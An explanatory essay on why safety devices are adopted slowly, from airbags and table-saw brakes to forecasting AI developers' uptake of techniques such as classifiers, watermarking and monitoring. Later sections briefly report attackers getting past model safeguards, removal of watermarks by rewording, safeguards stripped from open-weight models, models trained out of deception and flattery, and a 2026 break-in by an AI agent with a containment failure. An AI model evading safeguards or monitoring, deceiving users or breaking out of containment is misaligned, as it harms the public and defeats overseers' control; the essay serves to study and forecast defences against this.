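Frontal airbags had saved 42,856 lives in the United States by the end of 2012, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015). They cut belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions between vehicles by about 25%. Manufacturers had been cautious only partly out of self-interest. GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979) warned that an inflating airbag might injure someone sitting out of position, and early passenger airbags did kill some children.

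### The table-saw brake

SawStop's table saw brake can turn an amputation into a small cut. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through its blade, and the signal changes when skin touches the blade. Within a few thousandths of a second, a spring pushes a block of aluminium into the teeth and stops the blade. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* (2025) dates the invention to 1999. The inventor, Steve Gass, demonstrated it at a trade fair in 2000.

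Gass offered the large manufacturers licences for a royalty of up to 8% of a saw's wholesale price. They declined, objecting to the royalty, the cost of the parts and the risk of false alarms. The cheapest saws sold for under $200, so a brake that added even $100 would have raised their prices sharply. Gass says the manufacturers also had the fear that Galasso and Luo describe, that selling a safer model would help people injured by their other saws to sue.

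Gass and his partners set up their own company, SawStop, and have sold saws with the brake since 2004, but most saws still lack it. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw that had no such brake, and the big manufacturers still did not license Gass's system. Bosch launched a saw with similar protection in 2016, but stopped selling it in the United States after SawStop won a patent case against it.

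Gass asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a mandatory table-saw standard in 2003. The commission began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the proposed test, a probe approaching the blade at one metre per second could be cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres (Federal Register, 2025), which gives the saw about 3.5 thousandths of a second after contact to protect a finger. The commission estimated that table-saw blades sent about 30,800 people to American emergency departments in 2015.

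CPSC withdrew its proposed table saw safety rule on 29 September 2025, so the United States has no such requirement. To try again, the commission will have to publish a new proposal. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, CPSC objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. SawStop had tried to address concerns about competition in 2024 by promising to give up a key patent once the rule took effect. Consumer advocates expect the withdrawal to lead to more amputations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* (2025).

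A proposed rule is weak evidence that a mandate is close. The first airbag proposal came 15 years before the rule that lasted, and regulators abandoned the table-saw rule 14 years after they began work on it.

### Liggett's cigarette

During the 1970s the tobacco company Liggett developed a cigarette treated with palladium and magnesium nitrate, which changed how the tobacco burned. Tar from its smoke, painted on the skin of mice, caused far fewer tumours than tar from ordinary cigarettes. Liggett had the cigarette ready by about 1980 but never sold it.

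James Mold, a chemist who had helped run the project, testified in *Cipollone v. Liggett* in 1988 that the company's lawyers had stopped the cigarette because selling it would concede that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous. This is the best-known explanation, though Liggett disputed it. Liggett, like the makers of table saws, could have increased its legal risk on everything else it sold by offering one safer product.

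Later events suggest that the lawyers were not the only obstacle. Liggett publicly admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer, so it no longer had that secret to protect. In 2001 a sister company launched Omni, another cigarette that used palladium, and advertised it as lower in carcinogens. It sold badly, and studies of smokers who switched found only modest reductions in exposure. Liggett's cigarette had worked in mice but never in people, so it is weaker evidence than the airbag about what happens to safety devices that work.

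### Stability control, which spread before the law required it

Mercedes-Benz and its supplier Bosch introduced electronic stability control in 1995. Two years later, a Swedish magazine's test driver rolled a new Mercedes A-Class while swerving as if to avoid a moose. Mercedes stopped deliveries for several weeks and then made stability control standard on the model. NHTSA later estimated that stability control prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in SUVs.

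Manufacturers had put electronic stability control in 29% of the 2006 models sold in the United States before the regulator proposed a rule, and they planned to reach 71% by the 2011 models. The rule, issued in April 2007, required it in all light vehicles by the 2012 models, 17 years after the system was first sold. The rule added an average of only $58 to the cost of a vehicle, partly because many vehicles already had the system and most others had the anti-lock brakes it builds on.

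The 71% may overstate what carmakers would have done unprompted, because Congress had ordered a rule in 2005. The 29% is better evidence, since manufacturers had designed most of the 2006 models before that order. The regulator credited its rule with preventing 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year, or a little over a quarter of the total. Mashaw and Harfst think even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that manufacturers would have stayed at 71% forever without the rule.

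Some safety features have spread even faster. NHTSA reports that every 1968 car model sold in the United States had a steering column designed to collapse in a crash, although the standard requiring one took effect midway through that model year. These columns reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12%. Here too, manufacturers were under government pressure. Congress had passed a car-safety law in 1966, and the federal government had already set a similar standard for the cars it bought.

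A safety device required in all new cars still takes years to reach most drivers. In 2012, every new car and light truck had stability control, but only about a fifth of all cars and light trucks on the road did.

### How long proven medical practices take to reach patients

Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000) is the source of the common claim that it takes 17 years for 14% of medical research to benefit patients. The paper calculated the two numbers separately.

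For the 17 years, Balas and Boren took nine recommended practices, including flu vaccination, mammograms and eye examinations for people with diabetes. They compared how many eligible patients were getting each one with the number of years since a landmark trial had supported it. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so it would take 50/3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half of patients. They estimated that results took 6.3 years to get from research databases into reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for the rest. Adding 1.4 years for acceptance, publication and indexing gives:

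0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 6.3 + 9.3 = 17 years

The 14% is what remains after four losses, which Balas and Boren took from earlier studies. Researchers never submitted 18% of their studies, journals did not accept 46% of the rest, 35% of those published lacked usable numbers, and databases indexed half of the remainder too poorly for reviewers to find:

0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 14%

The 14% therefore estimates the share of research that a reviewer could find and use. It does not measure how much research reached patients, and it includes studies of treatments that did not work. Forecasters should not use it as a deployment rate, or the other 86% as a non-deployment rate.

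The 17-year figure is more useful, but it measures the time until half of patients receive a new practice, not the time until its first use. It also assumes that use grows by the same amount every year, whereas new practices often spread slowly at first and faster later. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays. Many of the estimates were near 17 years, but the papers measured the delay between different events and gave little information about how much it varied. Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021) repeated the calculation for five practices in cancer control and got an average of about 15 years.

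If delays were exponentially distributed with a median of 17 years, about 18% of the practices that eventually reach half of patients would do so within five years (1 − 2^(−5/17)). For a proven practice that nobody is required to adopt, a forecaster could reasonably start from that figure and then lower it to account for the chance that the practice never reaches half of patients.

### Which conditions came before adoption

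| | Airbags | Table-saw brake | Liggett's cigarette | Stability control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's cost | High at first: a $225 option in the 1970s, over $800 in 1986 | High for cheap saws, plus a royalty | Possible lawsuits over other brands | Low: $58 a vehicle on average under the rule |
| Legal exposure | Ford feared lawsuits if it left people unprotected | Manufacturers feared suits over their other saws | The main obstacle, according to Mold | No major obstacle |
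| Mandate | Reversed twice, then lasting from 1984 | Proposed, then withdrawn | None | Came after wide voluntary use |
| Visible accident | Press reports of drivers who survived | Many injuries, but one at a time | None that a smoker could trace to one brand | The A-Class rollover |
| Customer demand | Weak until about 1990 | Enough to support one specialist company | Untested; weak for Omni | Enough for wide use before the rule |
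| Outcome | In all new cars after 25 years | On sale since 2004, but not in most saws | Never sold | In all new vehicles after 17 years |

Proof that a device worked was not enough to get it adopted promptly in any of these cases. The regulator accepted that airbags were effective even as it rescinded the airbag requirement in 1981. Offering a device as an expensive option, a rule that the next administration could reverse, and a single lost lawsuit were also not enough.

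Manufacturers widely adopted airbags and stability control once the cost was tolerable and they had a reason to act before their competitors, or at least no later. For airbags, the reason was first a firm deadline with a practical way to meet it, and then customer demand. Stability control was cheap, and Mercedes needed it to rescue a new model. The fear that adopting a device concedes that older products are unsafe seems to matter most when a company already faces lawsuits over them. It did not stop carmakers from selling some models with stability control and others without it for years.

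The risk of lawsuits can make a company more or less willing to adopt a safety device. Ford's safety director said the company would always face litigation unless it restrained the people in its cars. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a company is more likely to lose a lawsuit by adopting a device or by leaving it out.

A single publicized accident can influence safety rules more than the number of lives at stake. A father on Long Island backed his car over his own son, and his account helped persuade Congress to require better rear visibility. The resulting rule, issued in 2014, led manufacturers to install rear cameras at an estimated cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life saved, according to Mashaw and Harfst. NHTSA had earlier estimated that car safety technologies cost about $544,000 per life saved on average. Table saws injure tens of thousands of people a year, but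 no single injury has helped bring about a similar requirement.

### What systematic counts exist

Hand-picked cases like these can suggest which conditions affect adoption and how long it typically takes, but not how often it happens. The 17 and 25 years for the two car devices cover only devices that were eventually adopted. There seems to be no cross-industry list of safety devices that was compiled before the outcomes were known.

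Mashaw and Harfst examined all eight major car-safety rules that NHTSA issued between 2003 and 2013 and found that each largely required technology that manufacturers were already using, had promised to use or could easily add. A mandate may therefore indicate that a device is already spreading, and a forecaster who treats every mandate as the cause of adoption will overestimate the effect of a new one.

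Kahane's list of car technologies is longer, but it includes only those with a statistically significant effect on deaths in vehicles people had already bought, so it leaves out anything manufacturers never sold. It also omits glass-plastic windshields, designed to prevent cuts, which carmakers fitted to a few models between 1985 and 1987 and then dropped.

The best available figure comes from medicine. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn et al., 2003) checked patients' records against 439 measures of recommended care for 30 conditions and for prevention, and found that patients had received about 55% of the care recommended for them. This measures how often doctors followed recommendations, so it doesn't show how many practices were never adopted. Experts had also already endorsed these practices, and insurers often paid for them, so 55% is probably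 too high for a safety device that adopters have to pay for themselves.

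## Forecasting the adoption of AI safety techniques

AI developers can add a safety technique to a model without retooling a factory, and every customer then gets it at once. Adoption could therefore be much faster than it was for airbags. But the developer still has to pay for the technique. Nobody keeps a list of which techniques developers have adopted, so a forecaster has to build one.

### An inventory of twelve techniques

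It is best to write the inclusion rule before the list, because people tend to remember the techniques that companies use. A technique qualifies for the inventory below if:

- it changes how developers train a model, or checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal states
- its purpose is to make harm less likely, even if it also improves the product
- researchers had publicly shown by the end of 2025 that it worked on some model, at any scale

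A safety technique counts as adopted if, by early December 2026, at least one leading developer was known to have used it in a main model or product offered to the public.

| Technique | First shown | Adopter's cost | First use in a main product | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: the model practises on attempts to make it misbehave | 2014, on image classifiers | A constant search for new attacks | By 2023 | Nearly all developers |
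| Differentially private training: added noise limits what the model can reveal about any one person | 2016 | More computation and lower accuracy | None known | Google, in its phone keyboard and a small open model |
| Learning from human feedback: people compare answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer | 2017 | Pay for the raters | 2022, OpenAI | Nearly all developers |
| Debate: two models argue and a judge decides | 2018, on a simple image task | Several model runs and a judge for each question | None known | Researchers |
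| Constitutional training: the model corrects its own answers using written principles | 2022 | Low, since it replaces some human ratings | 2023, Anthropic | Anthropic; Google has used a variant |
| Filtering of training data: developers remove harmful material | 2022 | Some useful knowledge lost | 2022, OpenAI | Several developers |
| Text watermarking: word choices carry a hidden pattern | 2022 | Little computation, but some users may leave | 2024, Google | Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI in the EU |
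| Activation probes: a very small classifier reads the model's internal states | 2023 | Very little computation | By January 2026, Google | Google; Anthropic has tested them on live traffic |
| Sparse autoencoders: a second network splits internal activity into parts that people can interpret | 2023 | Computation and researchers' time | None known | Researchers and some safety auditors |
| Deliberative alignment: the model learns safety rules and reasons about them before it answers | 2024 | Extra training and longer reasoning | 2024, OpenAI | OpenAI |
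| Input and output classifiers: separate models block dangerous requests and answers | 2025, in the version costed below | 23.7% more computation at first, about 1% later | 2025, Anthropic | Anthropic; Google and OpenAI have similar systems |
| Inoculation prompting: training instructions permit a bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more widely | 2025 | Very low | 2025, Anthropic | Anthropic |

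Some of the dates are debatable. Simple content filters existed before 2025, for example, and researchers first used probes to study neural networks in 2016.

A technique with no known deployment may still be in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), nobody outside the companies knows how much developers use AI assistance to help people judge a model's answers in training. Debate is one such method. The report also says that interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders, have seen little use in production, although Anthropic began to analyse its models' internals during safety testing in 2025.

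For five of the nine adopted techniques, about a year or less passed between the demonstration and first use, whereas car makers took 17 years to put stability control in every new car. But in all five cases, the adopting company's own researchers had produced the demonstration, alone or with others. Companies often publish a technique when they are already using it or about to, so these short lags don't show how quickly they would adopt an outsider's idea.

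### The adoption rate

Developers have adopted nine of the 12 techniques, or 75%. With so few cases, a forecaster needs an interval as well as a rate. One method starts by treating every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* adoptions among *n* techniques, the probabilities for the true rate follow a beta distribution:

rate ~ Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1)

Its mean is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. With nine of 12 techniques adopted, the mean is 10/14, or 71%, and the 95% interval runs from 46% to 91%. The number of adoptions in a future batch follows the corresponding beta-binomial distribution, which gives a 97% chance that developers will adopt at least four of the next ten techniques, if those resemble the 12 in the inventory.

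These 12 techniques may not be representative, since they are among the best known of the hundreds that would meet the inclusion rule. The adoption rate across all of those is probably lower. The table shows how much the result depends on the inclusion rule and the definition of adoption.

| Change to the count | Adopted | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 of 12 | 71% | 46–91% |
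| Leave out techniques first shown after 2023 | 6 of 9 | 64% | 35–88% |
| Add machine unlearning | 9 of 13 | 67% | 42–87% |
| Add ten methods that AI agents found in 2026 | 9 of 22 | 42% | 23–61% |
| Accept use in safety audits and minor products | 11 of 12 | 86% | 64–98% |
| Require a user other than the inventor | 7 of 12 | 57% | 32–81% |
| Require nearly all leading developers | 2 of 12 | 21% | 5–45% |

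Machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose a dangerous ability, is a borderline case of a demonstrated technique. It works in tests, but the *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can often reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

The ten methods from AI agents are a bigger problem for the count. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattering the user. For every behaviour, the agents' leading method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the method chosen for further testing also worked on a larger model. Each search used five agents for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, or at most about $960 per search, not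 counting the chips for training the models.

All ten methods date from 2026, and no developer is known to use any of them in a main product. If agents can produce working techniques this cheaply, demonstrations will multiply much faster than developers can adopt them, and the share of techniques adopted will fall even if models become safer. A better measure may be the share of known problems for which developers use at least one working technique.

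Seven of the 12 techniques have spread beyond their inventors, though that count is generous because it includes Google's variant of constitutional training and other companies' own versions of classifiers. Without those two, the count falls to five and the estimate falls from 57% to 43%. When a company's own researchers have just announced a technique, 71% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that some developer will use it. A better estimate of the chance that a competitor will use it is between 43% and 57%.

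### When pressure exceeds inconvenience

In a simple model, a company adopts a safety technique when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, customers or investors, from the public, or from the law. Inconvenience includes financial cost, lost quality, unfamiliar software, complicated procedures, and work the company is bad at, such as managing large numbers of human raters.

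In this model, a safety technique can go unused for three reasons. There may be almost no pressure to adopt it, so even an easy technique is ignored. There may be some pressure, but too little to outweigh the inconvenience. Or the technique may make the product so much worse that only very strong pressure would be enough. Researchers can help most in the second case, by making the technique cheaper and easier to use.

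The drawbacks of a safety technique can shrink considerably after the first prototype, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). An improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A later version added about 1% to the cost and refused 0.05% of harmless requests (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*).

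*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the savings came from. Each total below is a rough calculation that starts from the 23.7%.

| Step | Effect on the classifiers' cost | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | | 24% |
| One larger classifier reads the request and answer together | 50% higher | 36% |
| A small classifier reads everything and passes on the suspicious 10% | 5.4 times lower | 6.6% |
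| A probe replaces the small classifier and also helps with the final decision | 8 times lower | 0.8% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is measured against the 36% figure, not the original 24%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the classifiers' cost would have fallen from about $237 million to $10 million. If that developer were willing to pay up to $50 million for this protection, it would have rejected the 2025 version and accepted the new one.

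Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without waiting for the cheaper version. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's published safety policy required stronger protection in that case, so the pressure to deploy the classifiers was self-imposed.

Text watermarking is a better test of the model because the pressure to adopt it changed while the technique stayed much the same. When a language model could equally well write "grey" or "overcast", a random number normally decides which word it uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words decide, and anyone with the key can later check a text for the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the effect on speed is negligible and that the company found no effect on quality.

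OpenAI hired a researcher to work on text watermarking in 2022, according to its case study for the Partnership on AI (2024). The Wall Street Journal reported that the method had been ready for about a year by August 2024 (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). One insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

Watermarking ChatGPT's text was inconvenient for OpenAI mostly because it might drive users away. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives other reasons against watermarking. People could remove the mark by translating or rewording the text, and it might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These objections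 are sensible, but the risk of losing users would have given OpenAI a reason to stress them.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, in the European Union. The objections to watermarking still applied, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes it as an early technology with significant limitations. The main change was that EU law now required AI companies to make generated text identifiable. OpenAI first used watermarking about three years after it had a finished method, and the law seems to be the main reason it did.

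The law probably reduced the inconvenience as well. Suppose 30% of users would use ChatGPT a fifth less if it were the only chatbot that watermarked its text. OpenAI would lose 6% of its usage, much of it to competitors. If competitors watermarked their text too, most of those users would have no reason to switch, and the loss might be only 1% or 2%.

Google's decision to start watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 is harder to explain, because no law required it. Google may have had fewer users to lose, or more to gain as a search company from recognizing AI text, but these are guesses made after the event. The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure pressure directly, so a forecaster can explain any adoption or refusal by choosing a value that fits.

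The rest of the inventory fits the model loosely. Inoculation prompting costs almost nothing, and Anthropic adopted it within months. Learning from human feedback was expensive, but it made models much more useful, so the pressure to adopt it came from customers. The three techniques with no known use in a main product all have substantial costs and offer little that customers would notice. When forecasting with the model, it is best to list the costs and sources of pressure first, then ask which of them could change before the closing date.

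### Developers who knew the techniques but rarely used them

In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the largest companies and interviewed 25 European developers who build AI systems or integrate them into products. The researchers showed them 19 ways of protecting privacy, including differentially private training, and asked which they knew and had used. Most of the developers knew many of the techniques, but they reported little use of any beyond anonymization, data cleaning and a few others such as synthetic data.

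The reasons were largely the inconveniences in the model. Developers described the advanced techniques as expensive, slow or harmful to the system's usefulness. Nine commented on differential privacy, and several of them considered it the best method available, but few of the 25 could name a real case of its use. One said companies could prevent models from leaking personal data if they were not in such a hurry to release them.

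Pressure to adopt the techniques was also weak. Several developers thought users cared more about what a system could do than about privacy. Europe has had a strict data protection law since 2018, but it does not generally require a particular technique, so a company can often comply with a simpler one, much as car makers planned to meet the airbag rule with automatic belts. When asked what would help, 14 of the 25 wanted clearer regulations, standards or guidelines, and 11 wanted better tools.

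In the interviews, many developers also could not judge how well the techniques worked, and the 25 interviewees ranked five categories of privacy risk in 23 different orders. The model leaves out such uncertainty and disagreement, but a company may not adopt a technique if its staff can't agree on which problem to solve, even when pressure is high and the cost is low.

The study is small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Klymenko and colleagues also cite a survey of 198 software developers in which more than half reported using some privacy technology. Both results could be right if most of that use involved simple methods, but a forecaster should check whether "uses privacy technology" means deleting names or training a model with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

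### When every developer has to adopt

Only one developer has to release a capability for it to reach the public, but some risks remain until every developer has adopted a safeguard. For example, a person who wants help with a weapon can try each model until they find one without the safeguard.

Suppose there are five leading developers, each with an 80% chance of adopting a safeguard by a given date, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one adopts it is almost 100%. The chance that all five do is:

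0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33%

For a 90% chance that all five developers adopt, each would need about a 98% chance of adopting. Adding developers lowers the chance that all adopt. With ten developers at 80% each, it is 11%.

Universal adoption matters more for some risks than others. If a safeguard prevents a model from giving its users bad medical advice, each developer that adopts it protects its own customers, whatever the others do. If five developers of equal size each have an 80% chance of adopting it, the safeguard protects 80% of users on average. When the person who might cause harm can choose the model, forecasters should instead estimate the chance that all developers adopt the safeguard, since that person could pick a model without it. Open-weight models make universal adoption especially hard to achieve, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

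The inventory shows the same gap. Of the 12 techniques, nine are used by at least one developer and two by nearly all. Company safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, also show the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

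Infeasibility is unlikely to explain the difference between 18% and 54%, since at least one company had already made each of those commitments. The gap was widest for governance (matters such as internal audits and who can overrule a decision), where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. These scores measure what companies have written in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

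### Standards and law

A law or shared standard can make several developers adopt a safety technique at the same time. Text watermarking is the clearest example so far. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unshipped research project. The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. Information Age reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the rules, and Anthropic says the EU's code of practice has around 190 signatories.

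Companies that agree to adopt a safety technique may still deploy it differently. Anthropic chose to watermark Claude's text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI limited automatic marking to the EU and made it optional for businesses that use its API. A student in Canada could therefore get watermarked text from Claude and unmarked text from ChatGPT, so a question about adoption has to specify the country and the product.

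Sharing a technique also makes it easier to adopt. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, so Anthropic did not have to invent a method. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added Google's SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July. A standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, since one tool could then check content from all of them. At launch, however, OpenAI's tool recognized only OpenAI's content.

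Correlated decisions raise the chance that all developers will adopt a safeguard, even if each one's average chance stays the same. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a law that would give each of five developers a 95% chance of adopting a safeguard. Without the law, each has a 57.5% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 57.5% = 80%, but the chance that all five adopt is now:

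0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.575⁵ = 0.49, or 49%

That compares with 33% if the decisions are independent. Correlation instead lowers the chance that at least one developer will release a capability, because a common cause can stop them all. A forecaster who makes the same assumption about independence for both questions will probably get at least one of them wrong.

The law is less specific about most techniques in the inventory than it is about watermarks. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models and California's AI safety law, SB 53, both require large developers to have safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The penalty may encourage companies to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. These laws are a stronger reason to expect that developers will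 publish safety plans than that they will all adopt a particular technique.

### Incidents as triggers

An accident can increase pressure to adopt safety techniques much faster than legislation can. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the containment failure in September lasted only weeks, but the company introduced lasting safeguards. When it resumed training its most capable models, it did so without live internet access, and it said in October that it monitored every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its new safety reviews followed in November.

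OpenAI went from the break-in to new rules in about four months, compared with about three years for the text watermark. Restricting internet access and monitoring agents were known ideas before 2026, but the break-in made it much harder to justify leaving them out, and California's November lawsuit added to the pressure.

The two incidents happened within three months, so it is difficult to say which one prompted which safeguard. OpenAI might have introduced some of the safeguards anyway as its models became more capable. Still, the speed of the response is good evidence that an incident can shorten the adoption lag, at least at the company that caused it.

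The effect on competitors seems to have been weaker, since Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. An incident at one company may lead that company to adopt a safeguard without making it much more likely that all five will. If the public blamed a harm on AI in general, every developer would probably face pressure, and a new law could follow.

Companies sometimes act on a warning before anyone is harmed. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update. All three had already published frameworks that tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A forecaster can read these frameworks to see which test results would lead a company to act.

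A forecast of whether a developer will adopt a safeguard should account for possible incidents. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of adopting it next year if nothing goes wrong and a 60% chance if there is a serious incident. If the chance of an incident is 20%, the forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, double what it would be with no chance of an incident. The 60% should apply only to safeguards that would plausibly have prevented the incident, since a break-in by an AI agent, for example, gives a company little reason to watermark text.

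### Adoption and effectiveness

A widely used technique can still fail often. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the most advanced models have had adversarial training, yet attackers keep finding new ways to make them misbehave. The 2025 update estimates that skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the safeguards would stop about 93% of them (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so a developer could truthfully report that figure even though an attacker with ten attempts would have an even chance of success.

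OpenAI's text watermark has a similar problem. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector finds about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) when OpenAI sets it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The rate falls to 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words.

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 200.

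| | ChatGPT answers flagged | Students' own answers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the text | 160 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 5% |
| Users change a quarter of the words | 34 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 19% |

Watermarks should be easier to detect in longer texts. But a forecast that OpenAI would adopt text watermarking in the EU could be correct even if detectors missed the watermark in most shorter passages that had been edited.

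Legal requirements can widen this gap between adoption and effectiveness. A company that adopts a technique mainly to comply has reason to spend as little as possible and little reason to exceed the requirement. By contrast, Anthropic's later classifiers were both cheaper and harder to defeat than its earlier ones. Because a technique can be adopted without being effective, a forecasting question should specify how well it must perform, as well as who must use it and by what date.

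A forecaster can estimate how much harm a safety technique will prevent by multiplying the share of use it covers by its effectiveness. If developers that account for 80% of use adopt a filter that stops 90% of accidental harm where it is used, the filter prevents 72% of accidental harm overall. The same calculation would be far too optimistic for deliberate misuse, because attackers can keep trying or switch to a model without the filter.
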